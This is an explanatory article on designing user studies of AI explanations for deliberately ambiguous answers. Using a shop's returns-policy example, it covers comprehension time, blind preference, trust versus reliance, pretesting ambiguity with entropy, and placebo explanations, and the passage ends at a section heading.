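# User studies of AI explanations: measuring comprehension time, blind preference and trust when model answers are ambiguous

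## What these studies measure

In a user study of AI explanations, people read answers from an AI system, some with an explanation and some without, and researchers record how the explanation affects the readers' understanding, choices and attitudes. Researchers run such studies on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models write fluently whether or not their answers are correct. Some studies use deliberately ambiguous answers, which researchers write or alter so that readers can reasonably interpret them in more than one way. The researchers decide in advance which interpretation readers should reach (the intended reading). They then record whether readers reach it with and without an explanation, how long that takes, and which version readers choose when they do not know its source.

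In this field, an explanation is text or a display that accompanies an AI answer and describes what the answer means, why it should count as correct, or how the model reached it. Most published experiments deal with the last two kinds. A study of ambiguous answers mainly needs explanations of meaning, so much of the published evidence applies to it only by analogy.

### A returns policy with two readings

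Suppose the assistant on a shop's website tells a customer, "You can return blue filters and pumps within 30 days." If "blue" describes both nouns, pumps can be returned only if they are blue. If it describes only the filters, pumps of any colour can be returned. A customer with a grey pump needs to know which reading is right, but one with a blue pump may never notice the ambiguity, since both readings allow the return.

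An explanation can resolve this ambiguity: "Only the filters have to be blue; pumps of any colour can go back." The customer then knows what the answer means, but the explanation may misstate the shop's policy, so the grey pump could still be refused.

| Reading in the explanation | Shop's real policy | Result for a grey-pump customer who follows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any pump | Any pump | Sends the pump back and gets a refund |
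| Any pump | Only blue pumps | Sends the pump back and the shop refuses it |
| Only blue pumps | Only blue pumps | Keeps a pump that the shop would have refused |
| Only blue pumps | Any pump | Keeps a pump that the shop would have taken |

If the explanation gives the intended reading, the customer in every row has understood the answer, even though the answer is false in two of the rows. All four customers would therefore get the same score on a test of understanding.

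Whether a customer should act on the answer depends on the costs as well as on how likely the answer is to be true. Suppose the refund is £40, return postage is £4, and the shop sends back a refused pump at no extra charge. A customer who gives the answer an even chance of being true should return the pump, because the expected refund is £20, which leaves an expected gain of £16 after postage. If postage is £30, the same customer expects to lose £10 and should keep the pump or ring the shop first.

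### Understanding, liking, trusting and following

Comprehension means getting the intended reading right. Readers show it by correctly answering questions such as "Can a grey pump go back?", and their own reports of having understood do not count. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and concluded that explanations tend to raise people's sense of understanding, while results on tests of understanding are mixed. Most of those tests covered the model, such as what it will output for a new case, rather than the meaning of a sentence, but the gap between feeling and performance is still a good reason to test readers.

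Comprehension time is the time from when the text appears to when the reader gives a response that shows whether they understood it. Total time in the experiment is a poor substitute. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants took between 4.9 and 35.8 minutes to finish, and their times barely correlated with how well they felt they understood the AI model (r = -0.08) or how much they trusted it (r = -0.09).

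A preference is a choice between versions, and it is blind when the person choosing does not know which system or condition produced each one. People can prefer explanations that do not help them make better decisions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 11 participants preferred explanations that pointed to features of the case at hand, but 7 of those 11 made better decisions with explanations that showed them similar examples. That is a very small group, but a larger experiment, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), fits the same pattern: 63% of participants preferred an AI that gave deductive explanations to one that gave inductive ones, but the two types produced no significant difference in overall performance.

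In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for distinguishing trust from reliance, which researchers have often treated as the same thing. They define trust, following the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, as an attitude that a system will help a person who is uncertain and could lose something. Researchers measure this attitude with a questionnaire. Reliance is the act of following the system's answer or advice, which researchers can observe directly. Scharowski and colleagues point to two earlier experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction and found that explanations raised trust; the other used a survey scale and found no effect. These results do not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

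Attitude influences behaviour, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risk in the task. A customer who distrusts the shop's assistant may post the pump anyway because the phone line is closed. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an assistant helped 180 people with everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or finding an apartment. For half of them, it first asked two clarifying questions. Those participants felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers in which the researchers had planted an error. Their general trust in the assistant did not differ from the other group's, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

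The errors in that experiment broke requirements that participants could see, such as a return option or a budget. Participants accepted an error more often when a clarifying question had covered that part of the decision. The answers after clarification also fitted people's preferences, so the effect comes from the whole exchange, not the questions alone. The result still suggests a danger in the returns example, where a customer who has just had the meaning of "blue filters and pumps" cleared up may be less inclined to check the policy.

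Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong; overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still define and measure appropriate reliance in several ways. They stress that a person who accepts every answer from an accurate system will do well but is not relying on it appropriately, because they have not distinguished good advice from bad. An experiment must therefore include some wrong answers to test whether people can make that distinction.

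Other experiments show how far an improvement on one measure can leave the rest behind:

- In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), more explicit charts of how a biased model worked raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. For a biased model, lower trust is arguably the better outcome.
- In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw explanations did better on questions about which features the model weighed most, and better at predicting its output, but no better at detecting its mistakes. Participants in every group had already practised detecting mistakes during the main task, which may have hidden a difference.
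- In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2% when the answer cited no sources. It also raised agreement with incorrect answers, and participants who read an explanation of an incorrect answer were right only 17.2% of the time.

### Why researchers make answers ambiguous

An explanation can do little to improve comprehension when the answer is already clear. Suppose the assistant had written "You can return any pump, and blue filters, within 30 days", and 97 readers in 100 understood it. An explanation could add at most three percentage points, too few for a study of ordinary size to detect. If only 55 in 100 understand the ambiguous sentence as intended, an explanation could add up to 45 points.

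Researchers who study errors choose their material on the same principle. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted people to need the explanation, so they gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that few of them could solve unaided. Material can also be too hard. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, six of 21 people noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because hardly anyone in either group would have caught one.

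I think these studies give up a fair amount of realism. Suppose one real answer in twenty is ambiguous and an explanation lifts comprehension of those answers by 40 points. The average gain across all answers is only two points, while readers may have extra text to read every time. Customers on a real website can also open the policy page or ask again. Perhaps most important, the researchers know the intended reading when they write the explanation, whereas a model that produced a muddled sentence about pumps may also explain it wrongly.

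Deliberate imprecision does have practical uses, though. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested it as a way to handle doubtful content. For example, where a model's claim that a man moved to Paris in 1950 was probably wrong, the answer said that he moved to another country in the 1950s. The 148 participants trusted the AI more when it blurred or deleted doubtful content than when it displayed that content, with or without highlighting, and they rated the quality of the answers about the same. A reader can therefore trust an answer more while learning less from it. Blurring makes an answer vague by removing detail, whereas the sentence about pumps has two competing readings.

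### How close to real use

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divided evaluations of explanations into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on a real task. The shop would show explanations to half of its customers and count the pumps returned against the policy. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task. Volunteers who own no pump would read the sentence and say whether a grey pump can be returned. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A program scores each explanation on a stand-in for quality, such as brevity, which is reasonable only if earlier work with people has validated the stand-in.

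Studies of ambiguous answers belong to the human-grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of that level include a forced choice between two explanations, and a blind preference test is a version of this with the source hidden. Another example is forward simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output. A comprehension question is similar, but it asks people what the answer means instead of what the model will output.

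At this level, Doshi-Velez and Kim would ideally have the evaluation depend only on the quality of the explanation, whether or not the model's prediction is correct. That rule is right for comprehension, since a person can correctly understand a false answer, but it leaves out too much for trust and reliance. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires that a person could lose something, and volunteers reading about a pump they don't own have nothing to lose. Researchers therefore have to add stakes, as Palod and colleagues did when they paid participants $0.25 for each correct judgement of whether an answer was right.

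### Explanations that describe and explanations that persuade

Human evaluation also has its own bias. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. A persuasive explanation need not be deceptive. Herman's example is a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) 40 levels deep. Cutting everything below level 10 makes the explanation more persuasive in this sense, but also makes it readable.

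If researchers score explanations by how much people like or trust them, methods that cater to the user may score higher, get published and be copied, and nobody may notice that the explanations have become less faithful. Herman had statistical models of other models in mind, so the distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations applies only loosely to a sentence about pumps. A descriptive explanation of that sentence would give the reading that the assistant's source supports, even if it is awkward. A persuasive one might tell the customer with the grey pump what they want to hear, that any pump can be returned.

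Herman offered no data for the argument, but Palod and colleagues have since collected some. Participants rated one-sided explanations, which argue only that the answer is correct, as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, the highest share of any type. People who read these explanations accepted 74.0% of correct answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw no explanation. They also accepted 58.0% of incorrect answers, compared with 54.2%. With 25 people in each group, the difference on incorrect answers is about four judgements in a hundred and could easily be chance. Still, the type of explanation rated most helpful did not help people reject wrong answers.

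### What has and has not been combined

As of October 2026, no published study appears to combine deliberate ambiguity, comprehension time and blind preference. One may exist under other terms, since linguists, psychologists and computer scientists describe this kind of work differently. Existing studies cover the parts separately. Do and Geyer varied the precision of AI answers and asked about trust and perceived quality. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people on structurally difficult sentences without AI explanations, showing each word for 400 milliseconds and allowing five seconds for a comprehension question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people pick the more trustworthy of two AI answers, then pick again after explanations appeared beside the same pair. Participants' choices did not always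 match the quality of the answers.

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) measured both speed and preference. Its 30 participants preferred explanations in plain language to decision trees and were faster with them, but made more consecutive mistakes. If the same holds for ambiguous answers, a study that recorded only time and preference would favor the explanations that lead to more errors.

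## Writing ambiguous answers and checking that they are ambiguous

A study that measures comprehension time and blind preference for ambiguous answers needs answers that readers interpret in different ways. Researchers cannot check this by rereading their own sentences, because they already know what each one should mean. They have to decide what kind of unclear answer they want, then test the answers on other people.

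### Five ways for an answer to be unclear

| Kind | Example from the shop's assistant | What a reader can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | "We collect returns biweekly." | Twice a week, or every two weeks |
| Sentence structure | "You can return blue filters and pumps." | Any pump, or only blue pumps |
| Unclear reference | "If the pump doesn't fit the filter, send it back." | The pump goes back, or the filter does |
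| Missing detail (vagueness) | "You can return pumps for a limited time." | One meaning, with no deadline |
| Hedging | "You can probably return a grey pump." | One meaning, with doubt about its truth |

When an answer is ambiguous because of word meaning, sentence structure or unclear reference, researchers can list the possible readings, choose one as the intended reading and mark each reader right or wrong. A vague answer doesn't have separate readings to choose between. Readers may guess that "a limited time" means 14 days or 60, but the text doesn't give either figure. A hedged answer also has a single meaning, but leaves doubt about whether it is true.

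*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes vagueness from hedging using possible worlds, the ways things could be. A claim commits the speaker to the worlds in which it is true. "You can return pumps for 30 days" is true in fewer worlds than "You can return pumps for a limited time", so the vaguer claim is more likely to be true but less useful. Hedging keeps the claim and adds a report of confidence. That report can also be ambiguous, because an "80% chance" may refer to how sure the model is or to how likely the answer is to be correct.

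The kinds overlap. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the largest city in the United States, which is New York by population and Sitka, Alaska, by area. This could count as a missing detail or as two meanings of "largest." For a user study, it belongs with the ambiguous answers because researchers can list both readings and ask readers which one they took.

Some evidence suggests that hedging and unclear reference affect people differently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one that the person cannot see. The model often replied by repeating a loose description such as "the pink piece". In a study in which 210 participants read recorded exchanges, those who read the original replies accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the replies also described the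 chosen piece precisely, participants accepted 57%, although the replies sounded just as confident (about 86 out of 100 in both groups). Adding a hedge to about half of the replies about wrong placements cut acceptance further, to 36%, and lowered average apparent confidence to 59.

The hedge worked because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When they added the hedge based on the model's reported uncertainty instead, people accepted 50% of wrong placements and 60% of right ones, compared with 79% of right ones for the original replies. If a study mixes hedges with unclear references, researchers therefore can't tell which changed people's judgements.

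### Ambiguous questions are a separate problem

In a study of ambiguous answers, researchers should keep the question clear so that any confusion comes from the answer. An ambiguous question can get a clear answer. Suppose a customer who bought a filter and a pump asks, "Can I send it back?", and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can return the filter within 30 days." The reply is clear, but it may be about the wrong product.

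Most recent work is about ambiguous questions, though. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public set of factual questions, and 575 of the 1,000 had more than one valid reading. An example of the type is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses had the part in 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the ten models tested correctly labelled the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the models simply had to answer, typically more than 95% of responses contained a direct answer. Even the models that most often asked for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and supplying Wikipedia passages made them ask less.

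Those models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are old by late-2026 standards. Poelitz and colleagues tested some newer ones on the puzzle and found no steady improvement. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Finished products may ask more often than the bare models. Zheng and colleagues cite product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic that describes clarifying questions.

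The puzzle results also suggest that models handle vagueness and ambiguity differently. As the person's instructions became vaguer, all three models reported more uncertainty and placed fewer pieces. When the researchers added similar pieces to the board, so that one description fitted several, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, but reported uncertainty hardly rose. The models tended to choose one of the similar pieces with almost as much confidence as they had in the right piece. So I would not rely on a model to flag an answer that has two readings.

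Models also tend to pick one reading when nobody could know which is right. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 descriptions of unclear social situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. Nine of the 72 responses kept the uncertainty open, while the other 63 favoured a single reading despite hedging with words such as "maybe". One author coded all the responses, the team reported no measure of agreement, and the responses date from March 2025, so the exact share deserves little weight. But the result fits what Su and Cardie found. Asking a model ambiguous questions is a poor way to collect ambiguous answers, so researchers will usually have to write or edit them.

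How ambiguous a question is can also depend on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model with information about only one film can give only one of them. Larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full set. Ambiguity probably depends on the reader too. Someone who has only seen "biweekly" used for "every two weeks" will not find the word ambiguous, even though dictionaries also list "twice a week".

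### Writing an answer and its clear twin

Before anyone else reads the sentence, the researchers write down each possible reading, choose one as intended and record what each implies for a test case. For the sentence about blue filters and pumps, they might choose the reading in which any pump can go back, and use a grey pump as the test case. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) takes a similar approach to underspecified financial questions, computing a reference answer for each reading, such as profit before tax and profit after tax.

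Yuan and colleagues' rules for choosing situations are a useful check on ambiguous answers. They required that the behaviour support several plausible interpretations, that nobody could directly verify the other person's intention, and that different interpretations lead to different understandings or actions. The rule about actions applies here unchanged, because a test question can't distinguish two readings that lead the customer to do the same thing. The rule about verification has to change, because the researchers must know the intention even though the readers can't look it up.

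Next the researchers write a clear twin, a version with the same content and length but only the intended reading. Here they can reuse the same ten words:

- **Ambiguous:** "You can return blue filters and pumps within 30 days."
- **Clear twin:** "You can return pumps and blue filters within 30 days."

Reordering will not always work. A twin for "biweekly" needs different words, such as "twice a week", and then the versions differ in length and familiarity as well as clarity. Poelitz and colleagues added a precise description to the model's replies, which made them about five words longer, so part of the drop in wrong acceptances could come from the extra text. Their hedged and unhedged descriptions differed in length by at most two words, so length is less likely to confound that comparison.

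Tang and colleagues give three conditions for a valid clarification of a question, and these can be adapted for twins. Let W be the set of replies that the ambiguous version supports. For the grey pump, W contains "yes" and "no".

- **Uniqueness:** the twin supports exactly one reply.
- **Faithfulness:** that reply belongs to W.
- **Answer equivalence:** two twins that lead to the same reply count as equivalent, even if their wording differs.

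One test question is not enough to check these conditions. "You can return all filters and pumps within 30 days" passes the question about the grey pump because it supports only one reply, which belongs to W. But it also lets the customer return a grey filter, which neither reading of the original allows. The researchers should therefore add a question about a grey filter, where the answer should be "no" for both the ambiguous sentence and the twin.

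### Trying the pair on readers

Independent readers then interpret the two versions. Each reader should see only one, since someone who has read the other version already knows how to take the ambiguous sentence. The readers answer the test questions rather than judge whether the sentence is ambiguous, because people who look for a second reading will often find one they would not otherwise have noticed. Similarly, Su and Cardie found that many language models labelled clear questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, which is one reason to use people at this stage.

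Entropy gives a single number for how evenly the readers split. If shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the readers take each reading, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If 11 of 20 readers take the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence and nine take the other, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and the entropy is H = 0.55 × 0.862 + 0.45 × 1.152 = 0.99 bits. If the split is 18 to 2, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. For a sentence with two possible readings, entropy runs from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 1 bit, when readers split evenly. With three possible readings the maximum is 1.58 bits, so researchers should not use the same cut-off for both kinds of sentence.

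Entropy does not show which reading the majority took. The invented results below show why researchers also need the counts and the clear twin. In each split, the first number is how many participants took the intended reading.

| Sentence | Split on ambiguous version | Entropy (bits) | Split on clear twin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue filters and pumps | 11–9 | 0.99 | 19–1 | Keep |
| "Send it back" | 18–2 | 0.47 | 20–0 | Drop: most readers already understand it |
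| "Biweekly" | 2–18 | 0.47 | 19–1 | Drop: it misleads nearly everyone |
| "Light pumps" (pale, or not heavy) | 10–10 | 1.00 | 12–8 | Rewrite the twin or the test question |

"Send it back" and "biweekly" have the same entropy but very different problems. Explaining "biweekly" could raise comprehension by up to 90 percentage points, but mostly by correcting a misleading word. With "light pumps", readers also disagree about the twin, so the cause may be the question or careless reading.

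Twenty readers give only a rough estimate of how ambiguous a sentence is. After an 11 to 9 split, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all such readers who take the intended reading runs from about 34% to 74%. If the researchers keep any sentence for which at least seven of the 20 readers take each reading, a sentence that 80% of people read as intended would still pass about 9% of the time. Out of 40 such sentences, three or four would pass by chance. The main study should therefore measure the split again among new readers who see no explanation, because the sentences may be less ambiguous than the pretest suggested.

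The split also doesn't show whether readers were sure of their interpretation. Eleven people may have been certain of one reading and nine of the other, or all 20 may have noticed both and guessed. A confidence question after the test question would help distinguish these cases. The difference matters because a confident reader learns from the explanation that they were wrong, while a reader who guessed gets information they already knew they lacked.

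### Writing right and wrong explanations

For each sentence that survives, the researchers write one explanation that gives the intended reading and one that gives the other. These two both have 14 words:

- **Right:** "Only the filters have to be blue; pumps of any colour can go back."
- **Wrong:** "The pumps have to be blue too; pumps of other colours cannot go back."

Here, a "wrong" explanation is one that misstates what the answer means. An explanation can be right even if the answer is false, as in the example of the shop that refuses a grey pump. A careful study pairs both right and wrong explanations with both true and false answers. If all the wrong explanations came with false answers, researchers couldn't tell whether readers had misunderstood the answer or noticed that it was false.

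Zheng and colleagues prepared their material similarly, writing four paragraphs for each of 18 small decisions, such as how to install a lock. The four paragraphs covered every combination of two user preferences and meeting or breaking a fixed requirement. Each paragraph that broke a requirement had the same structure and about the same length as its correct partner. Two researchers independently checked all 72 paragraphs to confirm that the correct ones met the requirement and that each faulty one broke exactly one requirement. The same check would suit explanations, but the checkers should first read each explanation without the answer and write down which interpretation it gives.

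Researchers can measure how much readers depend on an explanation by giving some of them a wrong one. Suppose 55% of readers reach the intended reading unaided, 95% reach it with the right explanation and 15% with the wrong one. The explanation then changes comprehension by 40 percentage points in either direction. A truly ambiguous sentence gives readers no grounds for rejecting the wrong explanation, so accepting it doesn't show that they were careless. To test whether people check explanations, researchers need to give them something to check against, such as the shop's policy page. Zheng and colleagues did this by keeping the list of requirements on screen.

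Some participants will finish the session with a false belief about what the answer meant, which the researchers should then correct. Poelitz and colleagues told participants about the altered dialogue, and Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error. A study may also include placebo explanations to separate the effect of an explanation's information from the effect of seeing extra text.

### Making answers vague so that they are less often wrong

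The closest published experiment is *Hide or Highlight*, in which Do and Geyer worded doubtful facts vaguely. They took the idea from strategic ambiguity, which Eric Eisenberg described in 1984 in his work on communication in organisations. It means deliberately wording a statement so that people can interpret it in several ways or so that some details stay unclear. A shop manager who promises to "treat loyal customers fairly" commits the shop to very little, and each department can interpret the promise differently. Do and Geyer also cite earlier research in which deliberate vagueness helped speakers keep their credibility. Eisenberg's idea includes missing detail as well as competing readings, which may be why Do and Geyer call their vague text "ambiguity".

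The other source of the idea is conformal factuality, a statistical method that makes a model's claims less specific until they are probably correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) illustrates it with Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. A model that names the wrong town would be correct if it said only "Kentucky", because the true answer entails that Lincoln was born in Kentucky. In general, an answer y is correct if the true answer belongs to the set of statements that entail y. Making y less specific enlarges that set.

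The method uses questions with known answers to decide how far to back off. Suppose researchers have 99 such questions and want at least 90% of new answers to be correct. They proceed as follows:

1. For each question, they make the model's answer less specific in steps and record the point from which it stays correct.
2. They sort the 99 recorded points and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
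3. They back off by that amount on every new question.

The guarantee is an average over new questions from the same source as the 99. It doesn't promise that any particular answer is right.

In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto broke GPT-4's output into small claims and removed the least certain ones, without rewording the rest. On FActScore, a test built on biographies, this raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that steering the model towards reliable claims produces more useful output than filtering afterwards, especially when claims depend on one another.

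To reword claims, Jiang and colleagues ask a model the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they add the answers closest to it and have a model write a vaguer claim that covers them all. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019, because a short phrase can cover neighbouring years. They use questions with known answers to choose how vague the claims should be.

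These methods could supply the vague answers for a user study, but they will not reliably produce sentences with two readings, and they change precision to improve accuracy. *Hide or Highlight* has the same difficulty.

### What *Hide or Highlight* tested

Do and Geyer of IBM Research recruited all 148 participants from IBM. Each participant imagined being a journalist and read four short AI-generated biographies of people who were almost always unfamiliar to them, with a link to Wikipedia for checking. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct. Each participant saw the same one of five versions throughout.

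| Version | Treatment of doubtful facts | People | Trust belief (1 to 5) | Appropriate compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Left unmarked | 27 | 3.22 | 78% |
| Transparent | Highlighted | 29 | 3.23 | 66% |
| Attention | Left unmarked, with reliable facts highlighted | 30 | 3.31 | 78% |
| Opaque | Removed, with dots in their place | 33 | 3.87 | 86% |
| Ambiguity | Made vague | 29 | 3.87 | 90% |

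Trust belief is the average score on six questions about how trustworthy the system seemed. Appropriate compliance is the share of judgements in which a participant accepted a correct statement or rejected an incorrect one.

To make the vague version, Do and Geyer started from a public dataset in which a model had broken each biography into single facts and people had marked each fact as correct or incorrect. A language model then made each incorrect fact vague and combined the vague facts with the correct ones into normal sentences. The researchers edited the results by hand where the model had failed. Some edits widened the scope ("in New York" became "in the US") or approximated a date ("in 2004" became "around 2004"). Others added hedges such as "it is believed" or "probably", so the version called "ambiguity" mixed vagueness with hedging.

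Trust belief was significantly higher with the vague version than with the baseline or either highlighted version. On appropriate compliance, the vague version significantly outperformed only the version with highlighted doubts. Its lead over the baseline, 90% to 78%, could be due to chance. The versions did not differ significantly in participants' stated willingness to use the system or in how often they opened the Wikipedia link.

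Greater accuracy could explain the vague version's entire gain in trust over the original biographies. The originals contained 34 facts on average, about 43% of them wrong, and the rewriting removed those errors. Participants noticed the difference, rating the vague version's correctness at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for the originals. The opaque version, which removed the same errors without any vague wording, received the same trust score of 3.87, so we can't conclude that vagueness itself makes people trust an answer more.

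The compliance figures have a related problem. Suppose the false statement is that a man moved to Paris in 1950. A baseline participant reads that claim and must go against the AI's answer to reject it. Someone with the vague version reads only that he moved to another country in the 1950s, so the AI has given them no false claim to follow. Their better score is weak evidence that they can tell when the AI is wrong. Do and Geyer also relied on human labels to find the errors. A working product would have to estimate which facts were doubtful, and would sometimes make true facts vague and leave false ones specific.

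*Hide or Highlight* reports no comprehension time, and no side-by-side preference, since each participant saw only one version. It also did not test what readers took the vague sentences to mean. Readers rated the vague biographies about as complete as the originals (3.43 and 3.45). This is useful evidence that readers may not mind missing detail, although these readers knew too little about the people to notice what was missing.

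To separate vagueness from accuracy, an experiment needs all four combinations of the two. Suppose a man really did move to Paris in 1950, and different readers see these versions, with invented trust scores:

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "He moved to Paris in 1950": 3.9 | "He moved abroad in the 1950s": 3.8 |
| **False** | "He moved to Rome in 1930": 3.2 | "He moved abroad in the 1930s": 3.5 |

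In this example, vague wording lowers trust in the true answer by 0.1 and raises trust in the false one by 0.3. If researchers compared only the precise false answer with the vague true one, they would find a 0.6 gain in trust and might wrongly attribute it to vagueness.

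## Choosing comparison groups, participants and sample size

Once the ambiguous sentences have passed the pretest, the researchers decide who reads which version. If everyone reads an ambiguous answer with an explanation, the researchers can't tell what the explanation added, because they don't know how similar readers would do without it.

### What each group isolates

Comparing five groups distinguishes the main possibilities. The invented percentages are the share of readers of each version who give the intended answer, that a grey pump can be returned.

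| Group | What readers see | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | "You can return blue filters and pumps within 30 days." | 55% |
| Clear twin | "You can return pumps and blue filters within 30 days." | 95% |
| Placebo | The ambiguous answer, then "The answer above covers which items can go back and how long you have." | 58% |
| Right explanation | The ambiguous answer, then "Only the filters have to be blue; pumps of any colour can go back." | 93% |
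| Wrong explanation | The ambiguous answer, then "The pumps have to be blue too; pumps of other colours cannot go back." | 16% |

Comprehension is 40 percentage points lower with the ambiguous answer alone than with its clear twin. Adding the right explanation recovers 38 of those points. The placebo, which is also 14 words long but doesn't mention colour, adds three points, perhaps because the extra sentence makes some people reread the answer. The information in the explanation therefore accounts for the other 35. With the wrong explanation, comprehension is 42 points lower than with the placebo. The comparison between the clear twin and the right explanation may be the most useful one for the shop, because rewriting the sentence works about as well as explaining it and gives customers less to read.

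To learn whether an explanation also helps people judge if an answer is true, the researchers cross three variables: ambiguous or clear wording, placebo or right explanation, and true or false answer. The answer is true if the shop accepts any pump and false if it accepts only blue ones. Participants decide whether to post a grey pump and can open the policy page first. The eight combinations might produce these invented results:

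| Answer | Added text | Understood | Posted the pump, answer true | Posted the pump, answer false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Placebo | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Ambiguous | Right explanation | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| Clear | Placebo | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| Clear | Right explanation | 96% | 83% | 78% |

The explanation raises comprehension of the ambiguous answer by 35 points. It also makes people 25 points more likely to post the pump, whether or not the shop will take it. The gap in posting rates between true and false answers stays at five points, so the explanation doesn't help people tell whether the answer is true.

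### Placebo and bogus explanations

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) points out that researchers in this field seldom use placebo explanations. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used them in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, where 796 people compared pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw bar charts of the features that mattered most to each model and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. Some saw charts made with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. Others saw the weights of simpler regression models. The placebo group saw random weights in the same style of chart.

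People with SHAP charts chose correctly 61.6% of the time. That is 11.6 points better than guessing, but only 6.8 points better than the placebo group, who saw random bars and scored 54.8%. The placebo group scored 49.5% when listings had 19 features and 60.2% when they had eight more, although the bars were uninformative in both cases. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, despite a warning that this model would not always be the better one. That shortcut gives the correct choice in five of ten comparisons with the smaller set of features and six of ten with the larger, very close to the placebo scores. On the larger set, people who saw charts from ridge regression, one of the simpler models, chose correctly 46.7% of the time. Without the placebo group, that would have looked like guessing, but it was 13.5 points below the placebo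 score.

Placebo explanations also help separate satisfaction from usefulness. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared placebo explanations of chess puzzles with actionable ones, which people could use to solve puzzles. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the actionable group scored significantly higher on the puzzles. Placebos were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation.

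Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call an explanation bogus if it sounds plausible but has no connection to how the AI reached its answer. Bogus explanations are more specific than placebos. The study's 80 participants judged whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's predictions, half of which were right, and could change their answers. For 40 participants, each prediction came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written based on a randomly chosen section of the lyrics.

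Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's choice at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. The group with explanations reported less distrust of the AI, with a median trust score of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 for the other group. This is only weak evidence that people given bogus explanations follow the AI less while saying they trust it more. The share who switched was 7.5 percentage points lower with explanations, but the 95% interval runs from about 25 points lower to 10 points higher. On average, both groups switched in only 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The groups also differed before they saw any predictions, when those who would later get explanations took longer and judged 70% of the songs correctly, compared with 63% for the others.

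In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) also included a placebo when they tested explanations of energy forecasts on two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the presence of text, whatever its content, raised the models' confidence. Because the readers were language models, the result is at most a hint about people.

### Participants, payment and wrong answers

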